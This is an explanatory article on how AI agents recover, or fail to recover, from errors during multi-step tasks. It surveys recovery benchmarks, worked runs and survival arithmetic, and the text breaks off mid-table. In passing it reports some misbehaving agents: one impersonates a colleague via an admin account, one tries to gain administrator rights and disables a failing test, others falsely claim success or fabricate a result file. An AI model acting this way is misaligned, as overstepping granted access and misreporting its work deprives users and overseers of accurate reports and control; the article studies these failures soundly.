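# What AI agents do after an error: backtracking, recovery and runs that cannot be saved

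## What can happen after an agent makes an error

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents correct some of their mistakes within a step or two, never notice others, and sometimes notice a mistake but repair the wrong thing. Mistakes are common even in successful runs. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents on a command line and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error.

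### The loop, the context and the world state

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and the record so far, writes its reasoning, and picks an action, such as a click, a shell command or a function call. The program around the model, called the scaffold, executes the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the record. The loop then repeats. One pass through the loop is a step, and the full sequence of steps on one task is a run, or trajectory. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness", as does InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), which covers OpenAI's coding agent.

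Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop as a formula. The agent draws its next action from π(· | g, τ), where g is the goal, τ is the record up to the current step, and π is the agent's policy, its rule for turning a goal and a record into an action. The formula doesn't include the world itself, only the agent's record of it. If that record is wrong, an action that is sensible given the record can still be wrong.

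The context is the text and images the model takes as input when choosing its next action, including the record of its earlier steps. The world state is what the agent's actions have actually changed, such as files, database rows, settings and sent messages.

The context and the world state can disagree for several reasons. One is that the world can change after the agent observes it. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of an agent that looks after a small web shop. It reads in a configuration file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold in the file to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, because its context still holds the old number. Liu and colleagues also built 40 question-answering tasks in which a file changed just after the agent had read it. Claude Sonnet 5 answered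 20 of them correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when the files did not change. The tasks were designed to provoke the problem, so the results do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary work.

The scaffold can also introduce a disagreement when it shortens a long record. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified". An agent may also be wrong about what its own action did, as in the second of the two runs below.

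### Errors and failures

An error is a wrong step or wrong belief within a run, which the agent may or may not correct. A failure is a run that ends without completing its task. The distinction comes from the engineering literature on dependable computing, where an error is an incorrect state that may lead to a failure.

Many runs contain errors and succeed, as the 71% figure shows. A run can also succeed without repairing its error, which is a problem for anyone who measures agents by their pass rate. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted agents from the moment just after an error and let them continue. In one test environment, a set of simulated personal apps, 84 of these continuations completed the task. In 40 of the 84, the original error was still there at the end, which in some cases meant a duplicate payment.

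### Two runs, step by step

The first run is one of those that Duan and colleagues annotated. A web agent is searching for a flight on Delta's site and has to enter a departure airport. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle, there. It recognizes the problem at step 5, then reopens Delta's site and resumes the search at step 8.

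Duan and colleagues mark three moments in such a run. Onset is the step where the error first occurs, here step 3. Recognition is the first step where the agent shows it has noticed, either by acknowledging the error or by trying to fix it. Recovery is the first step where the error, or the obstruction it caused, is gone. Recovery does not require recognition. For example, an agent may flip back and forth between two product pages, learning nothing new, and then pick the product that meets the requirements without ever remarking on the loop. Of the 725 recoveries in the collection, 172 had no observable recognition point.

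The second run is from Zhao and colleagues. A coding agent built on GPT-5 has to build a website inside an existing git repository, a folder whose history the program git tracks. At step 2, it searches for the repository and issues a `cd` command to move into it. The command prints nothing and the agent stays in the folder `/app`, but it assumes the command worked. At step 6, it issues commands to set up a branch, again with no output. By this point the run has reached what the annotators call lock-in, the step after which they saw no further correct recovery. From step 7 to step 22, the agent writes every page of the site into the wrong folder and gets no error message. At step 23, 21 steps after the onset, it tries to stage the files and git returns the error "fatal: not a git repository".

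Both errors were small, and neither triggered an explicit warning at the time. A browser window shows where typed letters have gone, but a `cd` command normally prints nothing when it works, so the coding agent's empty output looked exactly like success. The agent could have caught the error by running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, but errors of this kind are difficult to catch because the agent has no particular reason to check.

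### What the agent can do next

After an error, an agent may *retry*, or issue the same action again, which makes sense when the cause was temporary. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) sorts error messages by their wording, and its transient class includes reset connections and "Too Many Requests" replies. A second class covers messages such as "must not be empty", which point to a value the agent has to change. Retrying will produce the same error, so the agent has to *correct* the action. A third class covers messages such as "permission denied", which neither retrying nor correcting the action will normally resolve.

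If the error has changed something, correcting the next action may leave the damage in place, and the agent has to *undo* it. Reopening the airline's site was an easy undo. It was also backtracking, because the agent gave up a line of action and returned to an earlier point. Cancelling a duplicate payment is harder, and some actions cannot be undone. Dokme and colleagues examined 129 errors before testing any agent on them. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that no available operation could fix 15, and could not determine whether the remaining 57 could be fixed.

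An agent can also *reroute*, leaving the obstacle in place and reaching the goal another way. Duan and colleagues count this as a recovery if the alternative path is valid. In another run from Zhao and colleagues, it was not. The agent had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. It used `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator rights, and the shell returned "sudo: not found". This meant only that the program was missing from the machine, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It eventually built the folder, with all the right access rules, under its own home directory, where it was no use. The agent could have seen its mistake from its second attempt, which had joined two commands so that `sudo` would run only if the folder creation worked. The shell again returned an error about `sudo`, so the folder creation had worked.

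Less useful responses are common as well. An agent may *repeat* itself, which differs from a retry because there is no reason to expect a different result. It may *give up*, although stopping and telling the user is the right thing to do when no available action can fix the error. Or it may falsely *claim success*, sometimes without inventing anything outright. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified anyway.

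These responses can follow one another within a run, and an agent can recognize an error correctly and still choose badly.

### Whether the environment announces the error, and whether the error changes the world

How an agent can respond to an error depends mostly on two properties of the error. The first is whether it produces an error message or some other explicit warning from the environment. An error without one is a silent error. The second is whether the error changes the world state or affects only the agent's record and beliefs.

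| | World state unchanged | World state changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | A search request ends in a connection reset | A payment goes through, but the reply times out |
| **Silent** | A `cd` command leaves the agent in the old folder | The agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and gets a success message |

Errors are easiest to handle when the agent is told about them and they have changed nothing, because there is nothing to clean up. The payment that times out is harder. The timeout warning makes it look as if the payment failed, so the natural response is to pay again, even though the first payment may have gone through. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a naive retry after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

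Faults are harder for agents to notice when they don't produce an explicit error. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers planted faults in the tools of coding agents. The agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials, but flagged wrong values that looked plausible in only 59%.

The worst errors are silent ones that change the world. The roaming example is from Dokme and colleagues, who point out that an agent's own errors usually involve a valid command that the system carries out and answers with a success message. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. It then spent the remaining 81 turns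 reporting that it was waiting for a reply, and never restored the account name.

An error can also move from one cell of the table to another. The failed `cd` at step 2 changed nothing, but by step 22 the agent had written a whole website into the wrong folder. There were now misplaced files to clean up as well as a false belief to correct. This is one reason it matters how soon an agent notices an error.

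### How much recovery is worth

A short calculation gives a sense of the stakes. Suppose that a run takes 100 steps, that each step goes wrong with probability 0.02, and that the agent repairs a share r of its errors. A step then leaves an unrepaired error with probability 0.02(1 − r). If a single unrepaired error is enough to sink the run, the run survives with probability

(1 − 0.02(1 − r))^100

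If an agent makes two errors per run on average and repairs none of them (r = 0), about 13% of runs end with no errors left. That share rises to about 40% if the agent repairs 55% of its errors (r = 0.55) and to about 82% if it repairs 90% (r = 0.9). Without any repair, it would have to make a tenth as many errors to reach 82%.

The middle value is close to what Duan and colleagues observed on tasks in browsers and desktop applications, where agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors, or 54.8%. On a separate set of web tasks the share was only 32.8%, which would put survival at about 26%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents seldom recover after their first mistake. So r depends a great deal on which errors one counts.

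The formula is also crude in assuming that repairs use no resources and that every unrepaired error is fatal. Wang and colleagues offer a slightly richer model in which an error contaminates a run, which can then recover or fail at each later step. With a 3% chance of contamination per step and a 5% chance per step that a contaminated run fails for good, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps if recovery never happens. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. These numbers are illustrative, like the 0.02 above, but here too survival depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from errors.

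A more serious problem is that the formula treats errors as independent, so a step is no more likely to go wrong after an error than after a correct step. Later evidence contradicts this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured errors in written reasoning where a model had to track a changing state, and found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Part of this gap may arise because hard stretches of a task produce several errors in a row, whether or not one causes the next. But there is also experimental evidence of self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

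If errors cluster while their average rate stays the same, more runs will have no errors, and the runs that do have one will tend to have several. Dependence between errors therefore does not simply make the survival figures too high. My reading of the arithmetic would overrate the agent in the runs where repairing an early error could have prevented the later ones.

Some researchers have tried to infer whether failures depend on earlier errors from how success falls with task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time fitted the data then available, and took this as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026) withdrew the hypothesis because the chance of failing seemed to fall as a task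 went on. One result in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) suggests the opposite. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks four times as long, whereas independence would predict about 33%. But the average across all ten models in that paper fell less than independence would predict, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to about 34%.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains why curves of this kind cannot settle the matter. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that the chance of failing per minute is constant within each task. Nearly all the hard tasks fail once they are long enough, the easy ones mostly succeed, and the combined curve flattens out. Agents then seem to become less likely to fail as they go, although this isn't true within any single task. Zhao therefore compared the same first steps in a shorter and a longer task, in four experiments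 with two open reasoning models. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task every time, and the largest part of the drop came from the longer lists in the model's prompt. So even the 0.02 can rise with the length of the task before the agent has made any error.

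## Counting errors and recoveries in recorded runs

The calculation above depends on r, the share of an agent's errors that it repairs. To measure r, someone has to read recorded runs, mark the errors that the agent made on its own, and decide whether the agent repaired each one. Small choices in these steps have large effects on the measured rate. For coding agents alone, published recovery rates range from under 3% to 95%.

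### A procedure for counting

The first step is to decide what counts as an error. Some differences between a run and a reference solution are valid alternatives, so Dokme and colleagues treated differences only as candidate errors. Their program replayed 4,568 runs and flagged 1,886 changes to the world state that departed from the reference. They took a balanced selection of these, had a model pick out the doubtful cases, and reviewed those one by one, judging each action by what the agent could have known when it acted. This method misses any error that doesn't change the world state, such as giving a user wrong information, so a full count also requires reading what the agent wrote.

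Each error then needs a recovery criterion, a description of what the record will show once the agent has recovered. In the flight search described earlier, the criterion could be that the browser shows Delta's search page again. It is best to write the criterion before reading on, because an annotator who already knows what the agent did next will be tempted to count it as a recovery. An attempted repair does not meet the criterion, nor does a message from the agent saying it has recovered. Completing the task is not enough either, as the duplicate payments in the previous section show.

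The annotator can now mark onset, recognition and recovery, leaving recognition blank where the record shows none.

Duan and colleagues count several failed attempts at a repair as part of one error, but they count a new error if the problem comes back after a verified recovery. Suppose an agent types into the wrong field and corrects this twice, then makes the same mistake a third time and moves on without correcting it. Under this rule the agent has made three errors and recovered from two, a recovery rate of 67%. An annotator who treated the whole episode as one error would record no recovery. The rule is reasonable, but an agent can raise its recovery rate by repeatedly making and correcting the same easy mistake.

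Some errors are unresolved when the record ends, and Duan and colleagues count these as unrepaired. That seems right if the agent chose to end the run, but if the run hit a step limit, the agent might have recovered with more steps. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for the time until an event, can account for runs cut off by a limit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to a different event, the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode. The paper treats runs that reach the 20-step limit without such a claim as "censored", meaning that the event had not happened by the last observation.

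The same method works for recoveries. Let d_s be the number of errors that agents repair s steps after onset, and n_s the number still open and under observation just before that. The share of errors still open after t steps is then

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d_s / n_s), taken over s = 1, …, t

Suppose there are ten errors. Agents repair four of them after one step, two of the runs then hit their limit, and agents repair two of the remaining four errors after two steps. A simple count gives 6/10, or 60%. The formula gives S(2) = (1 − 4/10)(1 − 2/4) = 0.3, so the estimated share repaired within two steps is 70%. This assumes that agents would have repaired the errors in the two cut-off runs at the same rate as the others. Runs often hit a limit because they are going badly, so the true share may lie between the two figures.

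### Recovery rates in ReInBench

Duan and colleagues used their rules to build ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 runs containing 1,403 errors. Of these runs, 986 come from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in browsers and desktop applications, where three models attempted largely the same 358 tasks. The other 273 are runs by GPT-5, each on a different task from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

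Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, independently annotated every run. Automatic checks and a further model review were then used to find inconsistent step numbers, conflicting labels and weak evidence. Three researchers checked every annotation by hand. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers went through the whole run again and discussed it until they agreed. They could see the models' labels, which may have led them to accept some plausible labels or overlook errors that both models had missed.

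| Model | Released | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Repaired | Share of errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Web | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Early 2026 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

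The three models' combined rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks, and GPT-5's was 32.8% on web tasks. This gap does not show that errors on the web are harder to repair, because no model ran on both kinds of task and the scaffolds differed. The web records also contain no screenshots, so the annotators may have lacked the evidence to count some repairs.

Comparisons between the three desktop models are safer. On the tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% and Kimi K2.5 repaired 52.7%, so the newer Claude model's lead over the older one does not come from easier tasks. The models also often succeeded on different tasks. Of the shared tasks where at least one model repaired all its errors, only one model did so on 52.9%, and all three did so on 7.8%. Some of these differences may be luck, because each model attempted each task only once.

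When agents recovered, they usually did so quickly, with a median time from the onset of the error to recovery of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. When an agent visibly recognized the error, it usually did so after about one step. The time from recognition to repair varied more, although on desktop tasks agents completed 73.3% of these repairs within two steps. The slowest recoveries took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks.

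These medians cover only the errors that agents repaired. In the desktop runs, agents repaired 54.8% of errors, and the median of two steps means that they repaired at least half of those, or about 27% of all errors, within two steps. Someone watching a run doesn't know in advance whether the agent will repair an error, so Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict this.

### Recovery per error and recovery per run

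Measuring recovery per error instead of per run can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose two agents attempt ten runs each. Agent A makes one error in every run and repairs it in six of them. Agent B makes four errors in every run, repairing all four in two runs and three of the four in the other eight. B has repaired 32 of its 40 errors, or 80%, against 60% for A. But A finishes six runs with no error left, and B only two. If a single unrepaired error is enough to ruin a task, A is the better agent.

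In ReInBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5, but it also made more errors and ended up with slightly more unrepaired ones per run. The difference is too small to say which agent is better, but it shows that a recovery rate per error should not be reported alone. Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by also reporting the number of errors per run and the share of runs in which no error remains.

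### Recovery and task success

At least one error occurred in 727 of the 1,259 runs. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none. Some runs therefore succeeded despite unrepaired errors, which the earlier formula assumed could not happen. Of the runs where agents repaired every marked error, 40% still failed.

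Partial repair was no better than none, probably in part because the partly repaired runs had more errors to begin with. A run must contain at least two errors to count as partly repaired, whereas a run with no repairs may contain only one.

The gap between 60.0% and 20.6% also looks like strong evidence that repairs lead to success. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) draws this conclusion from a similar contrast. In 1,805 coding runs, agents made about as many errors in passing runs (2.09 on average) as in failing runs (2.71), but they repaired 95.0% of the errors in passing runs and 73.5% in failing runs.

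However, an easy task may make both repair and success more likely. Imagine that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that every run contains one error. On easy tasks, the agent repairs the error 80% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time, whether or not it made the repair. On hard tasks, the figures are 30% and 10%. Repairs have no effect on success in this example, yet across all runs the success rate is 68% with a repair and 28% without one. That gap of 40 points is close to ReInBench's gap of 39. Differences between models can have the same effect, because a stronger model tends to repair more errors and complete more tasks.

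Tasks in OSWorld do vary this much. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, had an agent built on GPT-5 attempt each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%, so it solved roughly 42% on some attempts but not others. A repair could have decided the outcome only on these tasks. A better test would compare several runs by one agent on one of these tasks, some with the error repaired and some without. Even then, the errors the agent repaired might have been the less serious ones.

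A similar problem affects the question of whether one recovery helps with the next. Duan and colleagues paired each repaired error with every error that began later in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. In 200 pairs, the errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and agents repaired the later error in 76.0% of them. In the other 413 pairs, where the types differed, agents repaired the later error in 47.5%. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time.

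This is possible, but an error that an agent has repaired once is probably of a type it could already repair, so the 76.0% could arise even if the agent learned nothing from the earlier repair. The natural comparison is with later errors that followed an *unrepaired* error of the same type, but the 613 pairs include none. The pairs are also not independent. Five repaired errors in a row produce ten pairs, so a few runs can strongly affect the percentage.

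The evidence on speed is also ambiguous. Among same-type pairs in which the agent recovered both times, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of cases, including ties. If both step counts came from the same distribution and tied with probability p, the expected figure would be (1 + p)/2. Ties in 59% of pairs would therefore produce 79.4% even if agents did not get faster, and ties should be common when an agent applies the same short fix twice.

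### Newer models and other kinds of task

The models in ReInBench are between about ten months and almost two years old. Researchers have published counts for newer models, but the rates differ mainly because the researchers counted different errors.

Snorkel AI's recovery rates are among the highest. The eight models in its dataset date mostly from the second half of 2025, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, repaired 87.0% of its errors. A language model found and labelled the dataset's errors, about 4,000 of them. The largest group, 37%, was command-line mistakes, such as using an unknown option. Agents repaired 85% of those, so a count that includes every mistyped command will produce a high recovery rate.

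Recovery rates are much lower in *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which also covers command-line tasks but uses broader error categories, such as choosing the wrong strategy or failing to test the result. It tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B from February 2026. Even after being trained specifically to recover, the model repaired no more than 32% of its errors in any category except the misuse of commands.

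*GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of ReInBench on recent models. It rebuilt missions from Grand Theft Auto V as 150 tasks and ran six models on all of them. Annotators marked only the first error in each run and found one in 565 of the 900 runs. An error counted as repaired if, within the next ten decisions, the agent either completed the task or made renewed progress on two consecutive steps. Errors in runs that ended too early to tell counted as unrepaired. GPT-6 Astra repaired 65.7% of its first errors and GPT-6.1 Sol 49.3%, while the other four models repaired between 21.6% and 25.6%.

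Counting only first errors removes the difference between recovery per error and recovery per run, but ignores everything that goes wrong later. Across all six models, agents recovered more often from errors in the size or direction of a control input (36.3%) than from errors in reading the screen (19.6%). An agent that steers too far will usually see the car leave the road, but one that misreads the map may keep misreading it.

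Recovery rates are lower still when researchers start from failed runs. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) located the earliest harmful action that the agent never undid in each of 619 failed desktop runs. They then had each agent resume its own runs at points up to 25 steps after that action. GPT 5.5, released in April 2026, completed the task from 21.7% of these points, Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7% and Kimi K3 from 12.0%. These figures are not comparable with the 54.8% in ReInBench, because the agent had already failed to repair every error in this set, and recovery here means completing the whole task. The selection also puts strong agents at a disadvantage, because they fail fewer tasks and the ones they fail are presumably harder. GPT 5.5 had failed only 27 of the 184 tasks.

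Dokme and colleagues selected errors whose damage was still in place, whether or not the run had succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of their 12 models, corrected 21% of the errors without help. A complete recovery also required finishing the task, leaving protected data intact and, where there was a user, telling the user about the error. GPT-6.1 Sol did all of this for only 16% of the errors. The stricter definition can change how models rank. When given a repair plan in one environment, GPT-6.1 Sol corrected more errors than Gemma 4 31B (43% against 30%) but made fewer complete recoveries (19% against 24%).

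*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rate. It tested ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had to build a software feature in two to ten stages, adding to its own code each time. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agent never saw the results. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 (2.7%) ended with the whole feature working. An error counted only if it remained when the agent declared the stage finished, so this figure excludes the kind of quick repairs that dominate ReInBench.

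The agents did not know about most of the remaining errors. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. One of the researchers labelled 60 such stages without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with them on 56. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

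## How error messages and test results prompt a recovery

The coding agents in FeatureArc never saw the hidden test results, so it is not surprising that they missed most of their errors. Agents usually get more help, such as an error message, a failed test or an odd-looking page. These can alert an agent to a problem, but several things have to happen before the agent repairs it.

### From signal to repair

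Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describe a run in which an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a Python library, but the source folder belonged to the administrator account and was read-only. When the system denied its edit, the agent checked who owned the folder and tried to change the permissions, which the system also refused. By step 5 it had enough evidence to conclude that only someone with higher privileges could restore write access, and it should have stopped and asked for help. Instead it kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test and carried on until it ran out of steps.

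In a successful recovery, a signal appears, and the agent reads it, diagnoses the cause, revises its belief and acts on the new belief. In this run, the signal appeared but the final action was wrong. The steps in between are harder to establish because a record shows what an agent wrote and did, but not what it believed.

This process can fail at any step. Sometimes there is no signal, as with the failed `cd` command, or the signal carries too little information. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), a study of program repair, classes some test output as non-actionable, including timeouts that give no location and lists of failed tests that don't indicate which source files are involved. An agent may also overlook a useful signal or misdiagnose it, like the agent that took "sudo: not found" to mean it lacked permission. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents check the diagnosed cause before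 they continue a repair.

An agent with the right diagnosis may still change its next action without giving up the belief that led to the error, or it may not change its action at all. In *To Run or Not to Run*, commercial coding agents changed their code after executing it in only 49.2% of cases (67.5% for Claude Code and 31.0% for Codex). In some of the other cases, the code already worked and needed no change. *Wink* (2026) gives clearer evidence because its agents received explicit messages telling them to change course. In a sample of the runs that did not recover, researchers attributed 37% to agents disregarding the message.

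### Failed edits in 2024 and since

*SWE-agent* (2024) reported some of the first detailed figures on how agents respond to error messages. It gave GPT-4 Turbo an editor with a built-in linter, a program that finds syntax errors. The editor rejected any edit that introduced a serious error and showed the agent what was wrong. Few errors are easier to recover from, because the message arrives immediately and concerns the agent's last action, and the rejected edit leaves nothing to undo.

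Even so, 1,185 of 2,294 runs (51.7%) on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, contained at least one failed edit. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure. The agent ended 810 unbroken series of failed edits with a successful edit and 555 by doing something else, a recovery rate of 59%. The series that ended in a successful edit contained an average of 2.2 failed edits, compared with 5.6 for the others. When a model sorted 248 failed runs by cause, it attributed 23.4% to failed edits that the agent never recovered from.

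Edits that fail once are probably harder to begin with, so the drop from 90.5% to 57.2% does not show that a failed edit makes the next one more likely to fail. A recovery here means only that the editor accepted the edit, which could still be the wrong fix.

Wrong fixes were the larger problem even in 2024. The model that sorted the 248 failed runs classified 52.0% as having fixes that were incorrect or too specific. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) classified SWE-agent's failures on a later version of the benchmark and attributed 56.9% to the quality of the edits. In 39.7% of these, the agent had reached the right code, but its final patch abandoned or broke its own earlier progress. Some agents wrote a correct fix and then deleted it. A linter cannot warn an agent about this because the code is still valid.

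Many agents now edit a file by giving an exact piece of text and its replacement. The edit fails if the text is not in the file or appears more than once. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that unsuccessful runs had more "text not found" failures than successful ones, and more edits that reversed earlier edits. The best response is usually to reread the file and try again with its current text. An agent in *RealClawBench* (2026) did this and completed its task, although 26 of the 44 runs on that task failed.

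### The same error, delivered in different ways

When a tool call fails, the error text normally reaches the model in a tool message, the part of the context that holds a tool's output. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to see whether their next action depends on how the error is delivered.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of error. Three are the classes of error message described earlier: *transient* (repeat the call), *fixable* (correct the call) and *unrecoverable* (stop and tell the user). The fourth, an *ambiguous* error such as a missing file, has no single correct response. The first two experiments did not include ambiguous errors, and in the third the agent received no guidance on them.

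The first experiment used 60 invented scenarios, such as looking up a flight or a parcel, and gave each error to the model in four forms. In the first, the error stayed in the tool message. In the second, the tool message also contained a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." In the third, the researchers removed the failed call and restated it in a note at the end of the user's request. The fourth form was the same note with the guidance added. Two of the models show how much this mattered:

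| Model | Correct next action | Tool message | Tool message with guidance | Note | Note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Repeat the call | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct the call | 2% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Stop | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Repeat the call | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct the call | 98% | 93% | 92% | 100% |
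| Llama-3.1-8B | Stop | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

With an ordinary tool message, Qwen3-8B always stopped when it should have but almost never made a correct second call. Llama-3.1-8B did the reverse. Both models seem to be following a fixed habit more than diagnosing the error. A test with only refused permissions would therefore give Qwen3-8B a perfect score, and a test with only dropped connections would make Llama-3.1-8B look excellent.

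The note with guidance brought all the other models in this experiment to at least 98% on every kind of error, but Llama-3.1-8B still did not stop. Adding the instruction "Do not call any tool again" made no difference in 60 attempts. Placing a new user message after the failed call made the model stop in 59 of 60 cases.

In a second experiment, the researchers therefore left the failed call in place and put the note and guidance in a new user message. Llama-3.3-70B had stopped correctly 95% of the time with an ordinary tool message and 2% of the time with the earlier note. With the new message it stopped every time. For the models outside the Llama family, the two kinds of note worked about equally well on average. When the researchers inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions, the new message raised the share of correct next actions from about 21% to 56% for one model and from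 about 23% to 58% for another.

The guidance tells the model what to do, so these gains show that models follow guidance, not that they can diagnose errors. In ordinary use, some program has to classify the error first. A third experiment used simple text rules for this on ToolMaze, a benchmark with planted tool failures. The pass rate on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones, although the rules attached the right guidance to only 29.8% of the errors. Supplying the correct type for every planted fault raised the pass rate by another 17 to 19 points. The rules had no measurable effect on a second benchmark, which scored the final state after multi-turn tasks.

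In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. With ordinary error messages, the agent wrote a made-up result file in 5 of 12 runs. With the new message, it reported the refusal in all 12 runs and made up nothing. Telling an agent to retry can also be risky, as the earlier example of the timed-out payment shows. The paper recommends giving retry guidance only for calls that are safe to repeat.

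### Evidence that agents had but did not use

The notes helped even though the error text was already in the model's context, so having evidence in the context is not enough to prompt a recovery. Wang and colleagues at Villanova University studied 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents share a task. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on.

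In 29 runs (31%), an agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, an agent that made a new plan changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief, and the problem returned in a different form.

Anthropic's model Claude did all the annotation using a written protocol, and the study does not report checking its annotations against those of human annotators. Claude also judged what counted as evidence with hindsight, since it had the information that each run had failed.

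The absence of complete repairs does not show how often responses work in general. The study included only failed runs, and in each one it traced the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure. If an agent had fully repaired an error, the study would have traced a different one, so the method almost guarantees that no response removes the wrong state. Zhao and colleagues found that in 92% of successful coding runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs.

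The split between 41 runs and 19 is more informative. It suggests that, at least in failed runs, agents more often ignore contrary evidence than discuss and dismiss it. But even this is uncertain, because an agent may have considered evidence it didn't write about.

Chen and colleagues controlled the evidence better by taking solvable programming tasks and deliberately breaking the environment, in several cases so that only outside help could fix it. They used a set of rules to mark the step at which the agent had seen enough to know this. The agent reached that point in 98.6% of these runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. Yet agents made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often hit the limit, but the two GPT-5.6 models never did.

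The rules establish only what an agent had seen, so these figures alone cannot separate poor diagnosis from poor action. In a second test, agents also had a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, and the share of runs that hit the limit fell to 6.7%. The agents took just as long as before to collect the evidence, so many of them could evidently recognize a blocked task but didn't stop until they had an approved way to do so. The instruction to hand over persistent faults they could not fix may also have helped agents with the diagnosis.

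In ten runs, however, the agent used the tool to ask for help with a temporary fault that a retry would have cleared, and all ten runs failed.

### Whether the content of the feedback matters

In a typical repair loop, the model receives its failed program and the test output, then tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, the test output may have helped, or the extra attempt may have been enough. In *FeedbackEval* (2025), models repaired 53.1% of broken programs with only minimal feedback.

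Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated these effects with a placebo-style comparison. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model family from 2024, attempted 378 short programming tasks and had up to eight retries on the ones they failed. Some retries started from only the original prompt. Others showed the model its failed program with either a bare notice that it was wrong or the real test output. A final kind of retry also asked the model to diagnose the failure in writing.

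| What the model saw when it retried | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Original prompt only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
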